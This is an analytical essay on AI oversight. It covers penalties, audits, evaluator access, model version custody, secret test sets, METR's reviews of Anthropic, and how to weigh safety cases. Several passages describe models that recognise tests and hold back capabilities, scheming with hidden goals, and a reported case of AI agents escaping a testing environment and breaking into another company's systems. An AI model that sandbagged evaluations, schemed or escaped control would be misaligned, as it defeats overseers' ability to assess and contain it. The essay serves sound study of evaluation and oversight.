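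Overconfidence is harder to deal with, because a penalty's deterrent effect depends on how risky developers believe their models are. Suppose that the developers of dangerous models sincerely put the risk at 10%. They would apply even with a $4 billion penalty, and the risk after a clean result would return to 5.3%. If the regulator had set a $1 billion penalty and loosened its cut-off to match, expecting no dangerous applicants, the risk would be 8.1%. So a regulator should not rely on a penalty to loosen its test very far unless it has good reason to think that developers judge their own models accurately.

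### How the choice to apply changes the error rates

Deterrence also gives the regulator a reason to break its own rule. If only developers of safe models apply, every flag is a false alarm, and refusing and fining those developers seems pointless. But if developers expect officials to approve flagged models, those with dangerous models will apply too. In the running example of 1,000 models, suppose all 800 safe models come up for approval. If fewer than about 11 of the 200 dangerous ones do, a flagged model has less than a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an official with a 10% threshold would rather approve it.

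*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a regulator that decides case by case. A company starts with a private estimate of its product's quality, which is either high or low. It can pay for up to two public experiments before it submits the product or gives up, and the regulator approves a submitted product if it then expects the product to meet its standard. The regulator can deter companies with the worst products, but it can't reliably tell products just below the standard from those above it, so it approves some products that fall short and rejects some that meet the standard.

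In this model, raising the cost of submission can increase the number of bad approvals. The regulator takes a company's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and approves more readily, so more products that are slightly below standard get through. Tetenov's regulator avoids this by committing to a rule. An AI regulator that introduced a large application fee and then let its officials relax their standards could approve a larger number of dangerous models than before.

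Carpenter and Ting tested their predictions on American drug approvals, with mixed results. Their main measure of a bad approval was whether another developed country later withdrew the drug, which happened to 6.1% of 1,071 drugs. Among large companies' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced companies had fewer withdrawals, as the model predicts. The model predicts the reverse for drugs with short development times, but the only significant support came from a sample of 18 drugs, with revisions to safety labels as the measure.

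They also looked at a 1992 law that introduced user fees but sped up reviews, which probably made submission cheaper overall. Bad approvals should therefore have become rarer, but withdrawals fell significantly in only one of the groups they examined. On a second measure, whether a drug failed to reach at least five other developed countries, longer expected reviews were associated with more bad approvals.

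Error rates measured among applicants can mislead a regulator. Hossain and colleagues show that loosening a standard can increase the share of good applicants that the regulator refuses. The looser standard attracts companies whose products are only slightly better than existing ones, and these often fail the test. A regulator that looked only at its own decisions might think the change had hurt good products, even though it was approving more of them.

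A regulator also cannot see the applications it has deterred. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of the 16,723 drugs for which Carpenter and Ting had reliable clinical data, and some of the rest were still in development. Tetenov, discussing how to estimate a prior, also points out that a regulator's records omit the bad proposals its deterrent keeps away. If an AI regulator found almost no dangerous models among its applicants, such models could be rare, or its penalties could be working. The regulator could find out which by dropping the penalties, but if they had been working, developers would then submit the dangerous models.

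## Checking that a reported result is true

A penalty for flagged models works only if the regulator learns what the test found. When a developer reports a clean result, it may have misreported the test, or the test may have missed a real danger. Checking the report deals only with misreporting.

Suppose that in the running example, some developers whose models were flagged report a clean result anyway.

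| Share of flagged developers that report a clean result | Risk after a reported clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 25% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 13.6% |
| 100% | 20% |

A regulator with a 10% threshold should stop accepting unchecked reports if it thinks more than about 26% of flagged developers would lie. If an auditor confirms the result, the risk falls back to 5.3%. Even a perfect audit can't lower it further, because a fifth of dangerous models really do get a clean result. An audit therefore doesn't help a regulator with a 5% threshold, since the risk would still be too high.

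But when the test is good enough to matter, lying can remove most of its value. If L is 9, the regulator's expected loss is 0.80 if it refuses every model and 0.44 if it relies on audited reports. If the reports are not audited and a quarter of flagged developers lie, the loss from relying on them is 0.78.

The regulator doesn't need to audit every report if it can punish lying. Suppose that approval is worth $2 billion to a developer, that an audit always exposes a false report, and that a developer caught lying loses its approval and pays a penalty. If the regulator audits half of all reports, a penalty of $2 billion makes lying unprofitable. If it audits one in ten, the penalty has to be $18 billion. Developers release few frontier models a year, so it is probably easier to audit every report than to collect a penalty that large.

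### What each kind of check can find

The easiest check is to read the report closely. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Readers can find weak reasoning like this without seeing any company files, but they can't tell whether the numbers are true. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites, only some of which METR had seen.

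An outsider can also rerun a test using ordinary customer access. This can expose a false score, although small discrepancies are hard to interpret. Suppose the developer and the outsider each use 200 different questions of the same kind, and the model gets about half of them right. Chance alone could make their scores differ by ten percentage points. With 2,000 questions each, chance could explain a gap of about three points.

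Ordinary access has other limits. Charnock and colleagues point out that usage caps may keep the sample too small, safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and a check after release comes too late to prevent a bad decision. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) also found, in *Silent Updates*, that six of nine providers had terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking.

Testers learn more if the developer also gives them a version without safeguards, which shows the underlying capability. If they can also retrain the model or examine its internal activity, they may find capabilities that prompting misses, so this access can lower the miss rate as well as help check the original result. But a malicious tester could use the unrestricted model to help with a cyberattack, and even the probabilities a model assigns to each word can reveal its size and design.

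Charnock and colleagues group these arrangements into three levels. They intend the levels to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice calls for but does not define.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
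| AL2 | Limited view of the internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of the internals, with retraining | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Internal files can show whether a true statement leaves out something important. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version hedged more, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. From data in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)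 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later made its own decision on that question.

Rerunning a test would not have uncovered that difference in wording. But reviewing files takes staff time on both sides, and the company usually chooses which files to hand over. It helps if reviewers can compare what the company knows with what it plans to publish. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts.

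Evaluators who work inside a company can find things that nobody thought to send them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is the most demanding check for the developer, which has to trust outsiders with its secrets. It may also make the evaluators less independent, since it is harder to criticise people you work beside every day. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

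Investigators who work on a company's premises may still get little access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

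### How access changes the evidence needed

Auditors and developers mostly argue about access to the model, but auditors can sometimes make up for poor access with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured this trade-off by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how far into the target model it could see.

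In one task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the classifier's internals. In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer that answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive in this task, and the layers nearest the input helped most, presumably because they still contain some information about the input.

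The auditors were also tested on detecting lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and extra data and computing power helped modestly. When the lies were of a type the auditor hadn't been trained on, access to more layers did not always help, but larger auditors still did better than smaller ones.

Estimating a gap between groups is a measurement problem, like estimating a score on a capability test, so a developer that wants to protect its model's internals can offer more queries instead. Catching swapped answers means checking the developer's honesty, so a regulator that suspects misreporting should bargain for access to the internals. If it only thinks the sample was too small, it should bargain for more queries. This is only suggestive for dangerous-capability tests, because Goyal and colleagues didn't study any. Their classifiers were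 also tiny, and a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources.

### Whether the tested model is the released one

Even an honest result is of little use if the developer has since changed the model. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for what they call a chain of custody. This requires a company's safety document to name one exact version of the model and describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Customers must also still be able to use that version. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a query was the one in the safety document.

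All nine developers give their versions dated or numbered labels. Five document a label that customers can use to stay on a fixed version, and two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. Developers can also change the instructions, filters or routing around a model while leaving the model the same. Some of these changes make the system safer, but the old test results no longer describe what people are using.

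In the running example, suppose that any undisclosed change makes the test irrelevant and returns the risk to 20%. A regulator with a 10% threshold should then stop relying on a clean result if it thinks the chance of such a change is more than about 32%.

A developer could prove that the model it runs is the one that was tested by using a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The evaluator records the hash of the model's weights during the test, and an inspector later compares it with the hash of the weights on the company's servers. The filters and standing instructions need hashes too. Even a harmless change, such as compressing the weights to save memory, would produce a different hash, so the developer would have to explain the change or repeat the test.

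The inspector also has to know that the servers are using those files. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. Meanwhile, outsiders can send the same queries at intervals and look for changes in the answers. This can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the model has become more dangerous.

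Abraham and Bucknall measured only what companies disclose publicly. A company may have a complete internal record of every version, and a regulator could ask to see it.

### Keeping the questions secret

A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model on them, which raises the score on an ordinary benchmark. On a dangerous-capability test, a dishonest developer could instead train the model to fail those particular questions, so that it appears to lack a capability it still has.

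To prevent this, an evaluator such as SecureBio can keep the test set secret and run and grade the test itself. It can also publish a hash of the questions beforehand to prove that it didn't change them after seeing the results.

But the developer also has a secret, the model's weights. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them, and the set is no longer sealed. The developer can promise not to keep records, or the two sides can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that processes both secrets without revealing either to the other side. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

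Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. METR had to remove or revise nearly a third of its original tasks because of such faults. To let outsiders check, the evaluator could publish a random sample of questions after each round and replace them with new ones. If 10% of the questions are faulty, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty question.

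### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Their combined effort equalled about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

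METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

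| Analysis of the index | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR could look at Anthropic's internal scores, which reduces the doubt about whether they were reported honestly, but it still had to work out what the scores meant. It offered two explanations for why the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Even a correct index of well-specified tasks provides little evidence about research that requires judgment.

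METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

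METR had seen data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that its full case was stronger than the one it could publish.

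A reader with only the public figures could reasonably believe anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. To narrow that range, the reader has to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that nobody else outside the company can check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure what to make of it, so another team might well have reached a different conclusion.

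METR's right to describe the redactions is still valuable. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. With ordinary selective reporting, they wouldn't know that anything was missing. But readers who know only that a chart exists can't tell how far its contents should change the estimate.

Anthropic had more power over an earlier review, which it could have vetoed entirely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report with no access beyond the report itself. Anthropic made no redactions. After its comments, the researchers made only minor changes, which did not alter their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

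### Who decides what the public sees

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

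But both companies had privately sought the control over publication described earlier. Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the companies worried about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. The second would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

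Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's new access and said that METR would publish its results, but Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

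Companies have good arguments for some secrecy. Anthropic cites the risk that disclosure would help malicious people and competitors. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research could also speed up the whole industry, which would work against the purpose of a safety review. And a company that couldn't protect its secrets might refuse to let evaluators in. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's report but accepted them if the alternative was no report.

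In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) replies that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that others can't examine. An accountant can audit a company's books in private because accountants have agreed on how to do it. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to check. Other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what it shows. Cotra was expressing a personal view, not METR's.

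This reply is persuasive for tests with new or disputed methods, but less so for a simple count, such as the number of clean results in 100 runs, which an auditor can confirm in private. Companies also have little reason to hide such figures, since the number of runs or a test's false-alarm rate would hardly help a competitor train a better model. METR's assessment was a harder case because the evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research was largely facts about how Anthropic does research.

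A public body could read the unredacted evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. Members of Congress would then have the same problem METR had in deciding what the evidence meant, and would need expert staff to help.

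## Combining imperfect evidence in a safety case

An auditor can confirm that a model got a clean result, but the regulator still has to work out whether the model is safe to release. A safety case links the two through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to aerospace, carmaking and healthcare.

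### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is facts that people can trust, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety engineers also record doubts, called defeaters, about any of these parts.

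*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented example in which a developer claims that it could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer splits this into three claims: monitoring will spot the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five more, and they will shut the model down within another day. The total is seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the developer has to claim that too. Its evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful rehearsal, and the recorded doubt is that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure.

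In aviation and nuclear power, much of the evidence comes from the design. Lee and colleagues note that engineers in these fields build to a precise specification and mostly know how the parts can fail, while AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. Feakins and colleagues add that aircraft makers begin their safety argument with the design, rather than arguing that a plane is safe because it didn't crash in tests. Testing how engines cope with bird strikes, for example, is one step in that argument. Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. As long as AI developers have so little design evidence, their test results must support much more of the argument than an aircraft maker's do.

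### From a clean result to inability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early guide to safety cases for AI, compares an AI model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he doesn't steal, or because a trustworthy security chief says it is safe. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant. If a model couldn't cause the harm even with every restriction removed, nobody has to show that it is well guarded or well behaved.

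The argument starts from the test result that the model fails a set of proxy tasks, even after testers have trained it on worked examples. Clymer and colleagues list five other claims that must hold before anyone can conclude that the model cannot cause the harm.

| What else must be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The testers have identified ways the model could cause harm | They left out an important one |
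| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't cause harm in those ways | The harm doesn't require the skill that the tasks measure |
| The extra training brings out whatever ability the model has | The model could do the task by a method the examples don't show |
| The model will stay incapable while it is in use | Someone retrains it or gives it better tools |
| The testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as attackers and the model itself | A state has more money and expertise than the testers |

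The claim about proxy tasks is probably the hardest to support. Barnett and Thiergart note that it holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real act. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are and checking that results on one predict results on others before extending the results to less similar tasks. It suggests a minimum statistical fit (R²) of 0.25, which is a low bar for a claim about catastrophic harm because it would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained.

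A developer can make an inability argument safer by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and measuring the gap between the hardest version it can do and the real task. This margin shrinks as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6 Astra already has dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, so OpenAI could use an inability argument only for AI research.

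The later *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might fill in the steps for hacking risks. It describes each threat by its attacker, method and target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer looks for the easiest ways to cause harm, assuming that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. That assumption is reasonable for people, but tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for AI models. The developer then designs tasks that stand in for each threat and tests whether the model lets the attacker perform as well as a more skilled one.

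Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues have the developer monitor for attacks after release and respond to any it finds. That part of the case then rests on the developer noticing an attack and reacting in time, rather than on inability. The seven-day example is meant to support the claim that the developer can do this.

### How doubts add up

Suppose the test result is certain and a regulator is 95% confident in each of the five other claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the regulator doesn't know how the claims are related, it can rely on only 75%, which is 100% minus the five doubts of 5%. The chance would be that low if no two claims could be false together, and as high as 95% if they were always false together. Some overlap is likely, since testers who are worse than attackers at finding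 dangerous strategies will probably also have an incomplete list.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both calculations to the seven-day example, which has seven parts, including its supporting assumptions. With made-up confidence levels, some as low as 60%, multiplying them gave an overall confidence of 20%, and adding up the doubts gave a guaranteed minimum of zero. To reach 95% overall, each part would need about 99.3%. The researchers doubt that developers could achieve this for claims about future events, and the example is only a small piece of a full safety case.

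If one of the claims is false, the regulator loses its reason for reassurance and goes back to its prior estimate of the risk, but the false claim does not make the model dangerous. In the running example, suppose the test's error rates apply only if all five claims hold, and a clean result is otherwise uninformative. If the regulator is 77% confident in the argument, the risk after a clean result is 8.6%, compared with 5.3% if the argument were certain and 20% without a test.

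These calculations also penalise thoroughness, because each uncertain claim lowers the total. A developer that states its assumptions therefore scores worse than one that leaves them out. The calculations come from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The method lets assessors correct for the penalty by adjusting the figures by hand, but then the result depends on the assessor. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute numbers and recommend using them for comparisons. In a study that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and one had a positive view.

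Comparing options can be useful even when the numbers are rough. Suppose a regulator has 70% confidence in the claim about proxy tasks and 95% in each of the other four claims, which gives 57% overall if the claims are independent. Removing all doubt about the other four would raise the total to 70%, while raising confidence in the proxy tasks to 95% would bring it to 77%. The developer should therefore spend its next month finding better proxies, and this advice would hold even if the estimates had fairly large errors.

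### Tests that share a weakness

A developer can also support a conclusion in more than one way, so that it survives if one line of evidence fails. Google DeepMind did this in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument assumes that a model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind tested for both abilities and argued that the model did not have the combination. If the assumption is right, the conclusion holds as long as the model lacks at least one of them.

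Suppose there is a 20% chance that the stealth tests have missed the ability, and the same for the awareness tests. If the errors are independent, the chance that both have missed is only 4%. But a model that recognised tests and held back could fool both sets. If that possibility accounts for half of each 20%, the chance that both have missed is 11%. A third set with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 10%. If all three sets were independent, the chance that all had missed would be 0.8%.

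Dependence, the tendency to fail together, therefore helps when every claim has to be true, but hurts when one line of evidence is supposed to back up another, because the backup is then more likely to fail when it is needed.

A regulator with ten clean results should group them by how they could be wrong. Ten sets of questions that one team ran with the same tools, on a model that may recognise tests, deserve little more weight than one or two. An uplift trial or an examination of the model's internal activity would add more than another set of questions.

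In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that the awareness tests were narrow because most involved configuration settings. They considered the results moderate evidence that the model did badly at the skills tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked those abilities in real use. They chose not to publish a combined likelihood ratio because the results overlapped and the estimates would have been too subjective.

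The reviewers also questioned the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A model may not need to be aware of its situation if someone puts the relevant information in its prompt. Great damage doesn't always require stealth either. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and led to losses of more than $460 million. If the premise is false, better tests of stealth and awareness won't make the argument sound.

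### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Some harms are so serious that even a tiny chance of failure is too high. In 1993, the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot show that software is reliable enough for the most critical uses. The difficulty is easy to see with an assessor who has no other evidence and considers every failure rate equally likely. After k trials without a failure, the chance that the next m will also go without one is

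(k + 1) ÷ (k + m + 1)

A clean record therefore gives strong reassurance only about runs of use much shorter than the record itself. After a thousand clean trials, there is only a 50% chance that the next thousand will be clean. To be 99% sure of a million clean uses, the assessor would need about 99 million clean trials.

Makers of critical software can make a stronger safety case by using other evidence, such as how the software has performed elsewhere, mathematical analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. This evidence justifies a more favourable prior. But an assessor can rarely justify every detail of a prior, and those details can change the conclusion.

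Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by having assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits the method to Bishop and colleagues. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general solution for assessing whether the software will keep working.

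Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a reactor's shutdown software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and has no other opinion about its failure rate. The software then handles 1,000 test demands without a failure. The chance that it will also handle the next 1,000 could be anywhere from 88.1%, the conservative answer, to 100%, depending on what else the assessor assumes about the failure rate.

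The worst prior in this example puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate of about 1 in 1,200. Software with that failure rate has a 44% chance of passing all 1,000 tests and will probably fail in the next 1,000 demands. A much higher failure rate would worry the assessor less, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. Ten times as many clean tests would raise the conservative answer only to 90.1%, and no number of tests could raise it above 90.5%, because the assessor never claimed that the software was better than 1 in 10,000.

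The same method could apply to a model that must refuse dangerous requests. The regulator would state what it could defend about the harm rate, and developers could no longer gain by choosing a convenient prior. But the 90% in the example came from evidence about how engineers built the software, and AI developers have much less such evidence. A regulator that could defend only 50% could conclude far less from the same tests.

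The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative inference to trials that may be correlated. According to Salako and Muhammad, such work shows that even small departures from independence can matter a lot. They also warn that no single prior is the most pessimistic for every question. The worst prior for predicting the next thousand uses may not be the worst for estimating the failure rate, so an assessor has to redo the calculation for each claim.

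### Standards of proof

A regulator also has to decide how convincing a safety case needs to be. It could approve any model that is more likely safe than not. In the running example, it would then approve an untested model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. This rule makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is no worse than refusing a safe one.

A regulator could instead require the risk to be below a stated probability. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a fixed period of use, after which the developer would need a new assessment. They recommend lower limits for worse outcomes and cite the matrix used in aviation, which has five levels of severity and five of likelihood.

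A dangerous model may not cause a catastrophe, so a limit on the probability of catastrophe allows a higher probability that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe during the period, a 0.1% limit would allow a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. A clean result in the running example leaves a 5.3% chance that the model is dangerous, which is more than the 1% allowed.

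Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits because they think nobody can yet measure AI risks reliably enough to compare them with a number, and that trying would suggest a precision that doesn't exist. They accept that a limit in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Two officials could read "unacceptable risk" very differently, and a developer would not know which of them it had to satisfy.

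Under Assurance 2.0, the developer must leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. Assessors investigate each doubt, and the main claim counts as unsupported until they have resolved it or formally accepted the remaining risk. A developer can't offset a serious doubt about its proxy tasks with very strong evidence on something else. DeepMind's case would fail this standard. The company had listed several doubts itself and still expected its argument to hold in the near future, but the reviewers found that it had neither measured the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

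This standard depends on people thinking of the right doubts and agreeing on which are credible. A case could meet it only because the assessors failed to think of a serious doubt. A numerical limit allows for problems that nobody has thought of, although the allowance is a guess. It seems best to use both, first resolving the specific doubts and then asking whether the remaining probability of unknown problems is small enough for the harm in question. If the harm is catastrophic, the running example fails both standards, since its 20% miss rate gives a dangerous model a known and credible way to get through.

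### Whether behavioural tests can support these claims

A more basic objection is that no amount of this evidence would be enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden goals or that its catastrophic capabilities are limited. A model that conceals something during a test can give exactly the same answers as one with nothing to conceal. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may be true, if outsiders can't reliably check it or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

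Seth and Sankarapu limit the objection to the most serious claims and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower ones, such as whether a model is biased. For the most serious claims, they want evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such detectors would be a very good test if they worked as well on deception that wasn't set up for an experiment. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question by themselves.

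The objection is right about models that can hide a capability perfectly, because for them a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1. Behavioural tests still have some value for serious claims, because some dangerous models won't hide anything and the tests can catch those. But the regulator then has to estimate how many dangerous models would hide a capability, and more behavioural tests won't help it do that.

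Goemans and colleagues defend safety cases on more modest grounds. They argue that developers already rely on inability arguments, usually without spelling them out, and that writing down the steps shows where people disagree. The review of DeepMind's case supports this. Six people working about one day a week for three months, with little help from the company, identified which steps were weak and suggested how to strengthen them. They could do so because DeepMind had published its argument, including several of its own doubts. They would have had much less to examine if DeepMind had published only a table of scores and an assurance that the model was safe.

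Writing the argument down can also create false confidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely justify a decision already made. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case to set against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Even without risk cases, somebody outside the company needs the time and the incentive to look for flaws.

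AI tools make paper safety easier to produce, because they can write a coherent case that nobody at the company fully understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever approves a release should sign a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. Others could then test whether that person can explain the argument and predict what would overturn it. The team drafted such tests for a fictional robotics company but hasn't yet tried them on a real decision-maker.

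Barnett and Thiergart would legally require a developer that relied on tests to publish its assumptions, as far as security allowed, and have outside experts review its reasons for believing them. If the reasons were inadequate, the developer would have to stop, even if no test had found a problem. They think nobody can yet justify the assumption that testers have drawn out everything a model could do on its own, so many inability arguments would fail today under this rule. A less drastic rule would let the regulator give the test results less weight and ask for more evidence on the weakest step of the argument. Either rule requires the developer to submit its safety case before the decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

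## What laws require and what was decided when tests were inconclusive

In Europe and the United States, a developer can release a frontier AI model without a public body's approval. The law mostly governs what the developer has to test, write down and publish. The table covers the main rules adopted by December 2026.

| Rule | Evidence the developer must produce | Requirements about uncertainty | Power to stop a release |
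|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests of the model, including adversarial ones, and an assessment of its risks | Tests must reflect the state of the art | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A report that justifies each release | The developer must allow a safety margin | None beyond the Act's |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model | None | None |
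| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | None | None |

### Europe

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument.

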